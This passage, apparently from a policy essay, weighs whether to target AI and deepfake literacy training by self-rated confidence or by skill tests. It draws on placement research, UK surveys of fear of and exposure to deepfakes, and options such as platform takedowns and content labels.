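The closest thing to a real test of the argument comes from mathematics. American community colleges often use a placement test to decide which new students must take remedial ("developmental") courses. Kosiewicz and Ngo (2019), in *Giving Community College Students Choice*, studied a college that mistakenly let students choose their own level, and compared them with students placed by the test.

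More students chose the higher courses when they could choose their own placement. But women, Black students and Hispanic students made up a larger share of the lowest courses than under test placement, as the misallocation argument predicts. Self-placement improved results overall, but the gains went mostly to White, Asian and male students.

The overall gain is evidence against the argument that confident students would skip help they needed and suffer for it. Perhaps the test had been holding back students who could cope with harder work. A remedial course also delays students' progress towards a degree. Students who placed themselves too low may have lost time this way, which suggests that a course can harm people who don't need it.

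This was a single college, and students choosing a maths course have years of marks to go on. Most adults asked to rate their "AI skills" have never been marked on using a chatbot, so they would probably place themselves less accurately.

### Who is afraid, who sees fakes and who suffers from them

The calculations so far assume that protection should go first to the least skilled people. A government might reasonably start instead with the people who face the most danger or suffer the worst harm, and they are not always the least skilled.

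Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Deepfake*, surveyed 1,403 UK adults for the Alan Turing Institute shortly before the 2024 general election, asking how afraid they were of being targeted by three kinds of deepfake. Sixty-one per cent were somewhat or very afraid of fraud, such as a criminal imitating them to get money from relatives. Half were afraid of fakes that showed them saying something offensive or harmed them in a similar way, and 26% were afraid of pornographic fakes.

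Women were more afraid than men on all three. The paper reports that they were 127% more likely to fear pornographic deepfakes and 78% more likely to fear fraud, but its method compares odds. If these figures are increases in odds, about 34% of women and 18% of men feared pornographic deepfakes, and about 67% of women and 54% of men feared fraud.

Reported exposure showed the opposite pattern. Men were more likely than women to report coming across each kind of deepfake except those used for fraud, where the difference was not significant. Younger people also reported more exposure, though for fraud deepfakes the figure was highest among people aged 25 to 34 (13.6%).

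These answers count only the fakes that people noticed. Someone who believed every deepfake they saw would report none, so low reported exposure among older people could mean that they see fewer fakes or that they notice fewer. People also misremember. Sippy and colleagues listed six political deepfakes that had circulated and several they had invented. On average, 9.1% of people claimed to have seen each real one and 3.5% each invented one, so more than a third of the claims about the real ones may have been mistakes.

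Exposure also doesn't mean harm. Almost one in five people (18.8%) had come across a pornographic deepfake, but the person whose face it shows suffers most. Figures on that harm predate the current generators and don't agree. A 2019 count, cited by Sippy and colleagues, found that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography and that most of the people targeted were women. But in a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, men were more likely than women to say that someone had made, shared or threatened to share faked or altered images of them.

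The count was of videos, and one famous woman can appear in hundreds of them. The survey could only identify victims who knew about the images, and it included crude edits of photographs as well as AI fakes. Neither measured how much damage each case did, and neither is much of a guide to 2026, when anyone can make such an image from a single photograph.

| If help went first to those who | Men or women? | Younger or older people? |
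|---|---|---|
| Feel least able to spot AI-made content | Women | Unclear |
| Are worst at spotting deepfakes | Neither | Unclear |
| Are most afraid of being a target | Women | Not reported |
| Report seeing the most deepfakes | Men | Younger |
| Appear most in sexual deepfake videos | Women, in the 2019 count | Younger, though without good figures |

Allocating help by self-reported confidence would therefore send more of it to women, as would allocating it by fear or by the 2019 count, although women seem to be about as good as men at spotting deepfakes. By reaching more women, a self-rating rule might reach the people who need protection, but a course in spotting fakes would be the wrong help to give them.

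The case of older people and fraud is harder to settle. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study ageing and deception at the University of Florida, think older adults have particular difficulty with AI-made pictures, video and voices. Tests of deepfake detection have given mixed results on age. Even if older people detected cloned voices as well as younger people do, they might still deserve priority, because someone who loses her savings at 75 has little time to earn them back. Deciding whether they should have priority requires figures on who loses money to AI-assisted fraud and how much, but Sippy and colleagues asked only about fear and exposure.

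Self-rated ability would also have been an awkward rule for deciding who in that survey should get help. When asked whether they could spot a deepfake, 17.4% said yes, 16.5% said no and 66.1% weren't sure. An organiser could offer a course only to those who said no, about a sixth of the country, or include everyone who was unsure and offer it to more than four fifths, with no way to choose among the unsure.

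### The people in the pictures

A woman whose colleagues share a fake sexual video of her knows that it is fake. Training her to look for blurred edges would be useless and rather insulting. She needs someone to take the video down and someone to stop the person who made it.

A deepfake can also harm the person it depicts even when other people recognise it as fake. PsyPost describes experiments in which deepfake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the damage, and warnings about media literacy had almost no effect. These fakes were easier to spot than most because they used voice actors and showed politicians taking wildly uncharacteristic positions. That makes the result more worrying, since the damage persisted even though viewers had good reason to doubt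 the clips.

Those who need protection may also be unable to ask for it. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45, who were afraid of deepfakes and had only rules of thumb for checking whether something was genuine. Sultana and colleagues argue that social constraints can make it hard to verify an image, report it or repair the harm. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is. But a service that waits for victims to come forward will miss those who can't do so safely, and testing their skill won't identify them either.

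For harm of this kind, it makes more sense to train the people who might spread the video. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, people who overestimated their ability to judge videos were more willing to share them. A good course might therefore protect people other than those who take it. Self-ratings would be an especially bad way to choose whom to train, because overconfident people would say they didn't need the course.

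### Is testing worth the cost?

A test costs more than a questionnaire, and people who fail one may feel humiliated, but testing can still be the less expensive way to reach the least skilled people. Suppose that each place on the town's course costs £100. Filling the places by self-rating costs £303 for each of the least skilled people reached, even with the most favourable correlation in the table. With the eight-question test, the courses cost £185 for each of these people, plus the testing. The town could spend up to about £12 on testing each adult before the test became the more expensive method. For comparison, Sippy and colleagues paid their participants £1.05 for a survey that took about seven minutes.

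Qian and colleagues made a short version of their media literacy scale, with eight self-ratings and eight test questions. A version for AI would need its own questions, but the length is not a serious burden.

Getting everyone to take the test is harder than paying for it. If the test is optional, people who fear failing may skip it, and so may people who are sure they would pass. Who gets tested would then depend partly on how people judge their own skill, which is also the problem with self-reports. Employers and schools can make the test part of the normal day, but a town council can't, so it would reach fewer of the least skilled people than the table suggests.

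Stigma depends mostly on who sees the score. An employee who takes a test privately and gets her own result with a suggestion of what to learn next has less to fear than one whose manager gets a list of names. Qian and colleagues suggest "calibration exercises" that show overconfident people the gap between what they think they can do and what they can do. They think such people may be less receptive to training, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Officials who want to avoid stigma altogether can use test results to choose regions or workplaces without ranking individuals. Programs that don't use tests can also stigmatize people. For example, a special scam class for everyone over 65 implies that they are incompetent when no one has checked whether they are.

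### Is low confidence a problem in itself?

Someone who thinks she can't use AI may avoid a tool that would save her hours a week, or leave every decision about it to a more outspoken colleague. Policymakers who want to help people like her need self-ratings, because a test of skill doesn't measure confidence. In Ofcom's data, people who are confident in particular skills also tend to show better judgement, as do people who do a wider range of things online. Ofcom suggests there may be value in encouraging people who use the internet narrowly to do more, but a correlation can't show that this would improve their judgement.

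Low confidence is still not a reliable sign of low skill. The 59 Taiwanese teachers who rated themselves low and scored near the average do have a problem, but a beginners' course is an expensive way to treat it. Showing them their own test results might help as much. Nobody has compared the two, and doing so would be cheap.

Raising people's confidence can also do harm if their doubts are justified. Someone who rightly doubted her ability to spot fakes might leave a reassuring course open to everyone believing that she can now trust her eyes. So a programme that treats low confidence should still test people's skills to find out who should trust themselves more.

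### Could policy do without targeting?

Training everyone avoids having to decide who needs it. In the town, teaching all 10,000 adults at £100 a place would cost £1 million, or £500 for each of the 2,000 least skilled. Teaching everyone is the cheaper way to reach the least skilled if the lesson costs less than about three times as much as the eight-question test. Testing people first therefore makes good sense for a two-day course, but little sense for a five-minute page of tips.

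Universal training avoids selection by self-assessment only if everyone attends. Canada's basic AI course is open to everyone, but people still decide whether to take it. Their self-assessment therefore still affects who gets trained, as it would with a questionnaire, and so do free time and interest. Compulsory school lessons avoid this problem, but most adults have no equivalent.

Training everyone also exposes everyone to its side effects. In the image experiment by Geissler and colleagues, annotated examples of AI errors helped people catch 13 percentage points more of the fakes, but people also accepted four points fewer of the genuine pictures, a drop that could be due to chance. If the drop is real and one picture in a hundred is fake, people would doubt roughly 30 more genuine pictures for every extra fake they caught. Geissler and colleagues argue that lessons can avoid this side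 effect by focusing on a few strong visual clues, which fits their results but needs a larger test.

Cuihua Shen, a communication researcher who worked with Qian on the media literacy scale, objects to constant suspicion on other grounds. In an August 2026 article published by UC Davis, her university, she compares misinformation to pollution in a shared reservoir. She argues that being able to believe what we saw used to save mental effort, and that telling everyone to be sceptical leaves individuals to deal with a problem that platforms allow and may profit from. She adds that when someone falls for a scam, talking about training can distract from the system that produced the scam.

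This argument is about who should bear the burden, and Shen doesn't measure how that burden falls on different groups. But if courses make people more suspicious, and self-ratings send more women than men to them, women will do more of the doubting even though they were no worse at detection to begin with. Some people already doubt more than enough. In Ofcom's latest survey, 21% of UK adults said they always question the accuracy of mainstream news, and 19% said they always trust it. A lesson in scepticism could help many of those who always trust the news, but make things worse for those who always question it.

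Labels on AI-made content would take some of this work off individuals and help skilled and unskilled viewers alike, but they are hard to apply reliably. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where people examine suspect pictures together, notes that watermarks and records of origin work only if most companies adopt them, and that sharing a file on social media can strip the records out. Criminals also have no reason to label a cloned voice. Detection software gets worse when platforms compress and resize pictures. Keyrouz reports that users complained about the automatic labels YouTube announced in May 2026, worrying that they would mark ordinary edits as AI, miss synthetic videos and leave creators without a clear way to appeal.

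Duties on platforms seem the best replacement for targeting, at least for people depicted in fakes. In Sippy and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents wanted platforms to make it easier to report harmful deepfakes and have them removed. Removal doesn't depend on the victim's skill, and quick removal limits how many people see the video. But the power to remove content can be abused. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods penalises people and platforms that share content deemed false, and opponents of the law say ministers can use it to silence critics.

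The need for targeting shrinks further if people can no longer detect fakes. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, told Mother Jones in March 2026 that it had become "virtually impossible" to judge AI-made photos and audio by eye or ear. If she is right, detection courses have no distinct group of unskilled people to target, because nearly everyone is unskilled. Courses would do better to teach habits that work without detection, such as calling back on a known number before sending money. A test could still show who has those habits, and perhaps so could asking people what they did the last time a stranger asked them to pay.
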